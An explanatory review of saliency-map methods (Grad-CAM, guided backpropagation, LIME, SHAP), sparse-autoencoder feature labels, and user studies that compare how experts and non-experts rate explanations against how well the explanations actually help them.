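# How people evaluate saliency maps and feature explanations: non-experts, experts and the limits of user studies

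## What are saliency maps and feature explanations, and how are they tested on people?

A saliency map is an image overlay that marks the regions that count most towards a machine-learning model's output. If a model labels a photograph "husky", the map might colour the dog's face red and the snow behind it blue. A feature explanation is a label, a set of examples or a picture that shows what one internal part of the model responds to. Both are made for people to read, so researchers also test them on people. The results depend a good deal on who takes part and what they are asked.

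Most studies of saliency maps concern image classifiers, which are programs that take in the pixels of a picture and output a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer". The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the scores fit a large set of labelled pictures, so no programmer writes the rules. Older classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output and produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers in which a large number means that the filter's pattern appeared strongly at that place in the image. Anyone with access to the model can print these numbers, which researchers call activations, but there are far too many for the printout to explain anything.

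### From class score to coloured overlay

A saliency map shows input attributions, which score each part of the input (pixel, word or table column) by how much it contributed to the output. Methods compute these scores in different ways, so the pictures look quite different.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced what became one of the most popular methods. It works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, because the filters there already respond to things like object parts while the grid still keeps their rough position. Take a class $c$ with score $y^c$. For every cell of every feature map $A^k$, the method computes the gradient, which is how much the class score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of the map, and this gives the map one weight:

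$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{i,j}}$$

The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with every negative value set to zero (the operation ReLU):

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

A toy case with invented numbers shows the steps. Suppose that the class is "cat" and that the layer has only two feature maps, one for pointed ears and one for long snouts:

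$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the gradients of the cat score be 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 over the four cells of the ear map. Their average is 0.5. Over the snout map let them be −0.2, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, with an average of −0.5, since more snout makes "cat" less likely. The weighted sum and the final map are then:

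$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.5\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left quarter of the picture gets the strongest colour and the bottom left a faint one. The top right quarter gets none because its value was negative. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those regions probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. A real map from the networks they used had 14 by 14 cells, which form a soft blob when stretched over a photograph. The blob can show where the cat is, but it is too coarse to show whether the stripes mattered.

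Guided backpropagation gives a much finer picture. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) start from one unit of the network and pass a signal backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. At each ReLU, they set the signal to zero if either the signal itself or the value that came in on the forward pass is negative. They note that the result is no longer a true gradient. It looks like a precise line drawing of the edges of objects, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that for a picture with a cat and a dog, the drawings for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical. They therefore multiplied the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, cell by cell, to make one that is both sharp and specific to a class (Guided Grad-CAM).

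*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the network's internals. LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random sets of patches, and records the model's score for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the score from which patches are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each patch's coefficient is its attribution. The viewer sees only a few patches (at most ten in the paper's main image example), with the rest of the image grey. The same procedure works on text, with words in place of patches. Ribeiro et al. point out that no set of patches can explain why a model would label sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image.

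SHAP, which is common for tables of data, scores each input's contribution to a model's output using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Suppose a model uses age and blood pressure to predict the risk of an illness, and puts the average patient's risk at 10% and this patient's at 60%. If age is considered first, the estimate rises to 30%, so age adds 20 points and blood pressure the remaining 30. If blood pressure is considered first, the estimate rises to 20%, so blood pressure adds 10 points and age 40. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives age 30 points and blood pressure 20. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that this is the only additive method that meets three conditions: the scores must add up to the gap between the average output and this one, an absent input must get zero, and an input's score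 must never fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so when there are many, software estimates the average from a sample.

None of these displays has a caption stating which question it answers. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has never agreed on the purpose of a saliency map. "Why is this a husky?" and "Why is this a husky and not a shih-tzu?" can have different answers. Fur texture may distinguish the two breeds but be irrelevant to why the model classified the picture as a dog. A participant who sees a red patch over the fur has to guess which question it answers, and two participants may guess differently.

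### Features inside the model

An input attribution marks a place in the input but doesn't show which pattern the model picked up there. To find the pattern, researchers look at internal features, which are neurons or directions in a model's activations that respond to some pattern in the input.

Single neurons are the obvious place to start, and they are often a mess: the same neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, work from one proposed cause, which is that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, so the features have to share. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling them apart. It is a small network that takes in a model's activations $x$, rewrites them as a longer list of numbers $z$, and tries to rebuild the original from that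 list as $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large values in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. An alternative is to fix the number of active features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a classifier of news topics, turning 768 activations into 6,144 features, of which only 8 may be active at a time. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to an image model, turning the 768 activations for one patch of an aircraft photograph into 8,192 features, nearly all of them inactive. The hope is that a rarely active feature will stand for one thing.

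A feature is at first only a number, so to find out what it responds to, researchers collect the texts or images that make it most active, called its top-activating examples, and look for what they share. With thousands of features this is too much work for people, so a language model usually writes the label. Cunningham and colleagues then checked each label by having a language model use it to predict how active the feature would be on other texts. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Among their first five features, the label "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which made it useless for prediction. Even a feature with a clear meaning can be narrower than its label. One feature responded to some apostrophes, while other features responded to those in "we'll"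 and "don't".

Features in image models are usually explained with example images. In the user study for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), people compared pairs of neurons, and the released data identify the 16 training images that most activated each neuron.

Researchers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which simpler methods were better at detecting a known concept in a text or steering a model towards one. They argue that the tool's strength is finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. If they are right, the feature explanation matters more, because a reader who did not choose the concept has only the label and the examples to understand it.

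### Faithfulness and plausibility

People can find an explanation convincing even when it is wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish these qualities using two terms from earlier work. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. A program trained on human-written explanations can produce very plausible reasons for another model's decisions that have no connection to how that model reached them. To illustrate the harm, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case for that judge.

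Some researchers think faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it leaves something out and will be wrong on some input. Researchers test faithfulness without people, for instance by blanking out the marked pixels and checking whether the model's score drops. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that such tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

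### What researchers ask people to do

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies of explanations and found a wide range of measures. Most involve asking participants to do one of a few things.

The simplest method is to ask people which of two explanations they prefer. A similar method is a questionnaire on satisfaction or trust. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, define satisfaction as the extent to which people feel they understand the system, plus how content they are with the explanation. Following a definition from psychology, they define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to control them. Many studies are less careful and have participants rate a single statement such as "I trust the system's recommendation".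 All of these measures are subjective because they record what people report.

Performance measures record how accurately or quickly people do a task. One common task is to predict the model's output. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In a counterfactual version, the participant also sees the model's answer and says what change to the input would produce a different one. Kares and colleagues asked participants for a coarser prediction, the percentage of images in a class that the classifier would get right.

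Selvaraju and colleagues' own studies of Grad-CAM show how similar the two sorts of measure can be. In one study, 43 online workers saw visualisations of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and said which of the two each visualisation depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. This is a performance measure, but it tests whether people can read the picture and is weak evidence of whether they can predict what the model will do. In a second study, 54 workers saw visualisations from two networks that had made the same correct prediction, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. The more accurate network averaged 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. This rating is subjective, but the researchers could check it against the networks' known accuracy,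 which makes it more informative than simply asking people whether they trust a model.

Researchers also ask participants to find faults in a model. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, in part by relying on words like "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. Selvaraju and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that used faces and hairstyles to tell doctors from nurses. The researchers found these faults themselves. In a user study, they know the faults beforehand and count how many faults participants find or how many people succeed in finding them.

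Predicting outputs and finding faults are AI-focused tasks, in which people answer questions about the model. In an image-focused task, people answer questions about the image, such as which species it shows or whether there is a tumour, and the model is only an aid. To measure what the explanation adds to such a task, *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) recommends giving everyone the same task and model but withholding the explanation from a randomly chosen group. If the two groups do equally well, the explanation didn't help. The paper also recommends recording how well people and the model each do alone, because an explanation can help people do better with the model but still worse than the model would do by itself.

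The comparison also reveals overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Rong and colleagues call this "overtrust" and say studies measure it as the rate at which people agree with the model's wrong decisions. The opposite error is rejecting its correct ones. Davis and colleagues describe a study in which people identified a tree from a photograph of a single leaf. Those who saw the model's answer without an explanation scored about the same as the model alone, which suggests they were copying it. Those who also saw explanations did better than both that group and the model. In another experiment they cite, participants expected a system to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%.

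An older scheme sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts the explanation to work in a real application, with the people who would use it there, such as doctors making diagnoses. A shortened version of the task still counts if domain experts do it.
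- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay people can take part, so it is cheaper and the samples can be larger. Forward simulation and choosing between pairs belong here.
- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. It scores the explanation by some formal stand-in for quality, for example how few inputs it mentions.

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match their claims to the level of evaluation. A researcher who says that heatmaps help radiologists needs to test them with radiologists, or at least run an experiment with a closely related task. A formal score is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it tracks something people benefit from. Researchers often skip that step, and Rong and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of evaluation projects involve human subjects.

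### Who takes part

Participants fall into three broad kinds. Non-experts have no special training in the subject of the data or in machine learning; workers on online platforms are the usual example. Domain experts have training in the subject of the data, as radiologists do for chest X-rays. AI experts have training in building or analysing machine-learning models. Experts are scarce and expensive, so studies with them tend to be small. Rong and colleagues mention studies with fourteen medical professionals and with five radiologists, while the largest study in their survey that compared separate groups had 1,250 participants.

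The labels only make sense relative to a task. A radiologist who sorts photographs of birds is a non-expert, and a machine-learning engineer who reads X-rays has expertise in AI but not in medicine. Some samples fit none of the three labels. The 166 participants in Kares and colleagues' experiment were neither lay people nor AI specialists, but graduates in information or communication technology, chosen because they would probably understand what a saliency map is. Studies also sometimes group different kinds of experts together. In their discussion of small samples, Rong and colleagues treat medical experts and engineers at a technology company as people with professional expertise, although doctors and engineers use quite different knowledge to interpret a heatmap.

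A person's role is separate from their expertise. Davis and colleagues distinguish between a model's developer, its end user, and the person its decisions affect, such as a rejected loan applicant. Even if the applicant is an AI expert, they still want an explanation to give them a way to challenge the decision.

Doshi-Velez and Kim list a user's available time separately from expertise. The distinction makes sense because a doctor at the bedside is an expert with very little time, while a scientist with a large dataset may spend hours on a model's outputs. They suggest that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger and more sophisticated model that confirms facts they know. A year earlier, Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly guessed that machine-learning practitioners could read small networks of probabilities, while lay people would be more comfortable with a short list of weighted inputs.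 To test these hypotheses, a study has to vary one thing at a time. If online workers get a few seconds with a heatmap and engineers get an afternoon with an interactive tool, a difference between the groups could come from knowledge of the data, knowledge of AI, time or the display. Rong and colleagues describe a cleaner design by Anik and Bunt, who divided their participants into beginners, intermediates and experts in machine learning and took every group through explanations in the same four scenarios.

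## Do the explanations people like best also help them most?

Researchers who measure both how much people like an explanation and how well they do with it often find that the two don't match. People can be equally satisfied with explanations that differ in how much they help. In one experiment, most people preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer of the model's mistakes. But preference is easy to measure, and some researchers still use it as evidence that their new saliency map is better.

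### Three saliency maps compared

Kares and colleagues compared three popular kinds of saliency map on liking, performance and mathematical metrics in a single study. They randomly assigned 166 technology graduates, about half of whom had no experience with saliency maps, to see maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. Participants read how to interpret their kind of map and had to pass a short comprehension test. They then worked through 12 image classes drawn at random from the 1,000 that the standard classifier ResNet50 can recognise.

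For each class, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class the classifier would get right. They also predicted whether it would get each of six more photographs of the class right. At the end they filled in questionnaires on satisfaction and trust.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
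| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error of accuracy estimates (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the map scored best (out of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust, but the Grad-CAM group performed best. Its estimates were 2.2 points closer to the truth than the guided backpropagation group's and 3.2 points closer than the LIME group's. On single photographs, the Grad-CAM group significantly outperformed only the LIME group. Before the study, the researchers had predicted that people would like guided backpropagation most and perform best with it, reasoning that human vision favours edges over surfaces.

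Satisfaction may have been so similar because each participant in this study saw only one kind of map and had nothing to compare it with. Kares and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of 20 people by Khadivpour and colleagues, in which participants ranked the maps and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME.

Grad-CAM's lead in performance is small, and the display may account for some of it. The Grad-CAM maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint in the LIME maps and missing from the guided backpropagation maps. All participants could see the original photograph above the map, but the Grad-CAM group didn't have to match the two in their heads.

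The study also can't show that any of the maps helped, because no group worked without maps. A participant who ignored the maps and answered "75%" for every class might have made smaller errors. The same doubt applies to the judgements about single photographs, where Kares and colleagues describe error rates of 37% to 40% as only slightly better than chance. If the classifier was right on more than 63% of those photographs, a participant who answered "correct" every time would have beaten all three groups. Yet after the practice trials, 96% of participants agreed that they understood how to use saliency maps to evaluate a classifier.

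### The metrics chose a different map

Kares and colleagues also scored the maps on seven mathematical metrics. Three of these measure faithfulness. Deletion blanks out pixels, starting with those the map marks as most important. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the pixels in the same order. Monotonicity measures how closely the rise in the class score follows the map's values as pixels return. Of the other four, one measures robustness (how little the map changes when the image changes slightly), two measure conciseness, and one measures localisation (the share of the map that falls inside a box around the object).

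Guided backpropagation scored best on deletion, monotonicity, localisation and one of the two conciseness metrics. Grad-CAM scored best on insertion and the other conciseness metric, and LIME was narrowly the most robust. Metrics for the same property therefore ranked different maps first. A developer who picked the map that scored best on the most metrics would have chosen guided backpropagation, and users would have made slightly worse estimates with it than with Grad-CAM.

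A metric could still be useful if it predicted which individual maps people would read well. For each of 21 combinations of metric and map type, the researchers checked whether participants made better estimates for the classes whose maps scored better. Twelve combinations showed a significant association, but in seven of these a better score went with worse estimates. For example, people did better with Grad-CAM maps that were less robust. Deletion and localisation were the only metrics for which every significant association linked better scores to better estimates. These results are uncertain because each metric had only 12 values per map type, one for each class, so a few unusual classes could produce a pattern. A 2022 study by Colin and colleagues had also found that faithfulness metrics did not track how useful maps were to people.

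### What a satisfaction score measures

The satisfaction scores came from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). It has eight statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The first is that they understand how the system works. The others are that the explanation:

- is satisfying
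- has enough detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the system
- is useful for their goals
- shows how accurate the system is
- lets them judge when to trust it.

Researchers still use the scale: *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reprints all eight statements with slight changes in wording.

A high satisfaction score means that people feel they understand the system and have what they need from the explanation, but they may still misunderstand it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend separate tests of a user's mental model, or picture of how the system works. They propose that good, satisfying explanations lead to a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If that chain always held, a satisfaction score could replace a performance test, but they present it as a hypothesis.

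Some of the statements also concern things that participants can't judge well. Someone who sees only a heatmap can say whether it seems complete, but can't tell whether the model also relied on something the heatmap leaves out.

The evidence that the scale works is limited. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers on explainable AI to judge nine draft statements, and dropped one about irrelevant details because many found it confusing. People's answers were consistent across the statements. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good explanations of things like cruise control and deliberately bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The good explanations scored higher, but with so few raters the difference fell short of statistical significance. This suggests that people mark down explanations with faults they can see, but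 an unfaithful saliency map may not have any.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether an explanation with no new information can satisfy people as much as a real one. In the study, 189 online participants chose the best age for fictional people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the correct answer after each. One group got no explanation. A second group got empty explanations, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third got real reasons, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more cases without help.

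In the test, participants who had seen real explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.87 years for those who had seen none. The group with real explanations was significantly more accurate than the group with empty ones but not the group with none, although it earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than both. Satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent for real and empty explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

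The explanations in this experiment taught people about pensions and did not involve saliency maps. The researchers also wrote their own satisfaction questions, including whether participants enjoyed the agent. The experiment still shows that people can be just as satisfied when an explanation has taught them less. Shymanski and colleagues limit their conclusion to people without expertise, because some evidence suggests that experts' ratings are more informative.

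In another of their questionnaires, participants who felt that the practice had prepared them well did make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39). But they answered after the test, which had shown them their error on every case, so they may just have been reporting how well they had done.

### When a different task reverses the preference

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that people's preference between two explanations depended on the task they were doing. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. For each one, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered this question correctly 75% of the time.

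The AI gave two kinds of explanation. One was a set of four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar, from which participants had to draw their own conclusion. The other was a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the example photographs revealed the error. In another, the ingredient list included avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

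In the first experiment, 183 online workers saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. This is forward simulation, an AI-focused task. Buçinca and colleagues call it a proxy task because researchers use it as a substitute for real use. In the second experiment, 102 workers decided about the fat themselves, which is an image-focused task. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, and the rest had either the recommendation alone or no AI.

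On the proxy task, 62% of participants preferred the AI that gave examples. When people made their own decisions, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. In each task, participants also put more trust in the AI that most of them preferred. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation on the proxy task, and did about equally well overall with both in the decision task. But when the AI was wrong in the decision task, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with examples and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. So when making decisions, participants preferred and trusted the explanation that led them to rely too much on the AI more often.

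A designer could reach different conclusions depending on which of these results they used. People who had made real decisions gave ingredient lists better ratings than examples. Accuracy on the proxy task gives no reason to choose either. Only the decisions on which the AI was wrong show that examples were safer.

Buçinca and colleagues think that mental effort explains the reversal. Participants on the proxy task had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, and they rated ingredient lists as more demanding. People making their own decision could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that many did so with the ingredient lists, and that some may have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI.

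A follow-up with eleven people, mostly graduate students, fits this account. They made the same decisions in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as people had on the proxy task. Talking may have made them attend to the explanations, but they were also a different kind of participant from the online workers, which could explain the result just as well.

Unlike Kares and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues could tell whether explanations helped at all. People without the AI were right 46% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only its recommendations and 74% for those who also saw explanations. The explanations helped, but people who had them were still no more accurate than the AI alone. The two comparison groups were small (18 and 19 people), and the preference for ingredient lists only just reached statistical significance. The researchers repeated both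 experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

### Preference as evidence for new methods

Papers that introduce a new saliency method usually test it with mathematical metrics, and some add a user study. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of SHAP for images. Standard SHAP software scores rectangular regions of an image, while ShapBPT scores regions that follow the boundaries of colour and shape, so its maps have crisp outlines.

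In the user study, 20 graduate students with a background in machine learning ranked four maps for each of four photographs by how helpful they were for understanding the model's prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangular version of SHAP in 6%. ShapBPT's lead over rectangular SHAP was clear, but its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME were only marginally significant.

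The students said they liked the ShapBPT maps because they were clear and crisp, with little noise or blur. This is evidence about how the maps look, but it doesn't show that the students understood the predictions better, because no task tested their understanding. The crispness is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since the method builds its candidate regions from the photograph alone, before it uses the model to score them. Rashid and colleagues have separate evidence on faithfulness from tests that remove and restore pixels, and they call their user study small and preliminary.

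Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, kept the saliency method the same and changed how they trained the model. One model had ordinary training, and a second had adversarial training, in which the model learns from images with small changes designed to fool it. A third had adversarial training plus a step that smooths the model's feature maps. The researchers then asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate maps from all three models on two statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' scale: that the explanation was sufficient to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification.

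The smoothed model got the highest ratings, with 3.33 out of 5 for sufficiency and 3.14 for trust, compared with 2.08 and 2.02 for the ordinary model. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of participants chose the smoothed model's map as the easiest to understand, and 15% chose the ordinary model's. People described the ordinary model's maps as too noisy.

On both image sets in the study, participants trusted the smoothed model more than the ordinary one, although the smoothed model was wrong about twice as often on normal test images. The ordinary model classified 90.9% of these images correctly on one set and 89.9% on the other, compared with 80.8% and 80.3% for the smoothed model. In Selvaraju and colleagues' study of Grad-CAM, by contrast, people rated the more accurate network as more reliable.

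The smoothed model was far more accurate on images altered to fool it (53.9% against 4.8% on the first set), but participants saw only the images and maps, so they could not have known either figure. The ratings show that training changes how readable a model's maps are, but they are no evidence that clearer maps help people judge when to rely on the model.

Other studies from 2026 measure both preference and performance on a task with a right answer. For *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw only the part of an image that a map marked as important and had to name the object. Every method revealed the same amount of the image, so none could gain by showing more. Participants then saw the full image and its label before giving their preference. For *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants saw maps of images with at least two objects and had to identify the highlighted object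 before they learned the answer.

These tasks make it harder for a map to score well just by looking good, but they still test whether a person can recognise an object in the map. A map could score well by outlining the object neatly even if the model had relied on the background.

### The case for asking people what they like

Subjective measures still have a use. In most experiments, participants have to look at the explanation, but people at work can ignore it, and then it can't help them, however well it did in a test. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI and its explanations.

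Davis and colleagues trace the practice of measuring trust to the developers of early recommender and expert systems, who understood how their systems worked and wanted a sceptical public to accept them. In 2005, for example, Bilgic and Mooney argued that users must trust a system's recommendations to benefit from them. Davis and colleagues think this reasoning fails for neural networks, which even their developers don't fully understand. They argue that trust should grow as people use a system that proves reliable, and that a display designed to increase trust may hide what the system can really do. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

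Satisfaction can also be a goal in itself. Rong and colleagues treat it as part of usability, along with mental workload and ease of use. Ten of the 97 papers they surveyed measured it. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people sometimes ask for an explanation out of curiosity about why a system did one thing and not another. Someone who wonders why a website recommended a film may want only a satisfying answer, provided it is true. If two saliency maps lead to equally good decisions, it makes sense to choose the one people find easier to read.

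Such ratings are weak evidence of understanding, however. Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but tests of their understanding gave mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using subjective measures alongside performance measures. With both, researchers can distinguish an explanation that didn't help from one that might have helped if people had been willing to read it.

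## Do non-experts prefer simple explanations and experts detailed ones?

Researchers often expect non-experts to prefer simple explanations and experts to prefer detailed ones. A few small studies support this, but in several others non-experts chose the longer or more complex explanation. There is much less evidence that either group understands more with the kind it prefers. Most of this research uses tabular data and text, so it can't settle what people want from a saliency map.

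### Novice and expert data scientists

The clearest support for the expected pattern comes from *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which studied 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. The study gave them a model that predicted which Titanic passengers survived, along with SHAP plots of how the model used details such as age and ticket class. Participants thought aloud as they explored the data and the plots, in sessions averaging 68 minutes. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, using the plots or any other method they liked.

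Some of the plots showed much more information than others. A bar plot uses one bar per input to show how much that input affected the prediction for one passenger or the model's predictions overall. A partial dependence plot shows how the prediction changes as one input, such as age, varies. A decision plot shows how the inputs' contributions add up to a prediction. A counterfactual table puts similar cases side by side to show which changes would alter the outcome.

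Novices preferred the bar plots, which let them decide quickly without taking in much information, and called the denser plots "cluttered" and "noisy". Experts preferred the decision plots, partial dependence plots and counterfactual tables. They wanted to compare cases and draw their own conclusions, and they distrusted the ready-made interpretation in a simple plot. But they also complained that the dense plots were counterintuitive and that they couldn't tell how SHAP had calculated the values.

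The two groups' reading habits were the opposite of what their preferences suggest. Novices read the plots closely, asked what each colour and axis meant, and went back to them several times. Experts typically examined one representative plot and skimmed the similar ones.

| | Novices (11) | Experts (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred plots | Bar plots | Decision plots, partial dependence plots, counterfactual tables |
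| Share of session spent on the SHAP tutorial | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| Share of session spent on the SHAP plots | 31.6% | 32.1% |
| Correct answers | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| Standard deviation of correct answers (percentage points) | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Confidence in answers (1 to 7) | 5.95 | 6.1 |

Naqvi and colleagues attribute the novices' higher score to their closer reading, but the gap is small enough to be chance. It amounts to 6.7 percentage points, or less than one question in ten. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far it would vary from one sample of this size to another, is

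$$\sqrt{\frac{16.4^2}{11} + \frac{17.3^2}{12}} \approx 7.0$$

The gap is about one standard error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from experts leading by about 8 points to novices leading by about 21. The study is therefore not good evidence that either group understood the model better.

The scores also can't show which plots helped. All participants had access to all the plots before they answered, so novices with only bar plots couldn't be compared with novices who had the dense ones. The novices' dislike of dense plots seems to have come partly from inexperience, since they often misread these plots early on and became more accurate during the session. One novice recalled a dependence plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, although in the Titanic data women survived far more often.

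The novices in the study by Naqvi and colleagues were less experienced practitioners rather than lay people. The study sorted people mainly by their score on a test of AI literacy, with novices between 33% and 66% and experts above that. Novices rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 4.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.4 for the experts, and 21 of the 23 participants had a graduate degree. Someone who has never trained a model might react differently from both groups.

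### Do experts gain more from detail?

*Explaining AI Without Code* reports a study in which 10 machine learning novices and 10 experts used a no-code program for building models. Everyone produced the same three explanations: a partial dependence plot, a SHAP explanation of a single prediction, and a ranking of the inputs by how much the model's performance drops when each input's values are shuffled. The researchers randomly varied only whether people viewed the three one at a time or all together, which made no significant difference to satisfaction.

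Novices rated the explanations higher than experts did, and experts were more critical of how complete and detailed the explanations were. If the groups did not really differ, a gap in satisfaction at least this large would appear about 8% of the time (p = 0.082), and researchers usually require less than 5%. Novices also reported more trust, but answers to the trust questionnaire were not very consistent with one another (reliability of 0.60, where 0.7 is the usual minimum).

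The researchers conclude that novices benefit from simple, visual explanations and that experts need depth. Their experiment did not test this, because it did not vary how simple or detailed the explanations were. A proper test would randomly assign people within each group to see either a simpler or a more detailed version. The novices were happy with the same explanations that the experts found incomplete, so there is no sign in the ratings that novices needed anything simpler. The experts may have given lower ratings because they wanted more detail, or just because people who know a subject well are harder to please.

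*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied the complexity of the display in two experiments with 546 people in total. A model predicted Boston house prices from 12 details, such as the number of rooms and the local crime rate. The first experiment tested three types of SHAP chart. Each participant answered questions about two houses and saw a different type of chart for each.

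The simplest plot was a bar chart. The second was a waterfall plot, which lays the bars end to end so the reader can follow the sum from the average price to the predicted one. The third was a force plot, which puts the inputs that raise the price on one side of the prediction and those that lower it on the other. Some questions were about which inputs mattered most and whether they raised or lowered the price. Others tested whether people understood that the contributions add up to the prediction, which a waterfall plot shows directly and a bar chart doesn't.

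Collaris and colleagues expected people with more experience of AI, better cognitive skills or more familiarity with charts to benefit from the complex plots, but found no such benefit. Whatever their skills and experience, people did equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, and seemed to do worse with force plots. The researchers tentatively recommend the bar chart.

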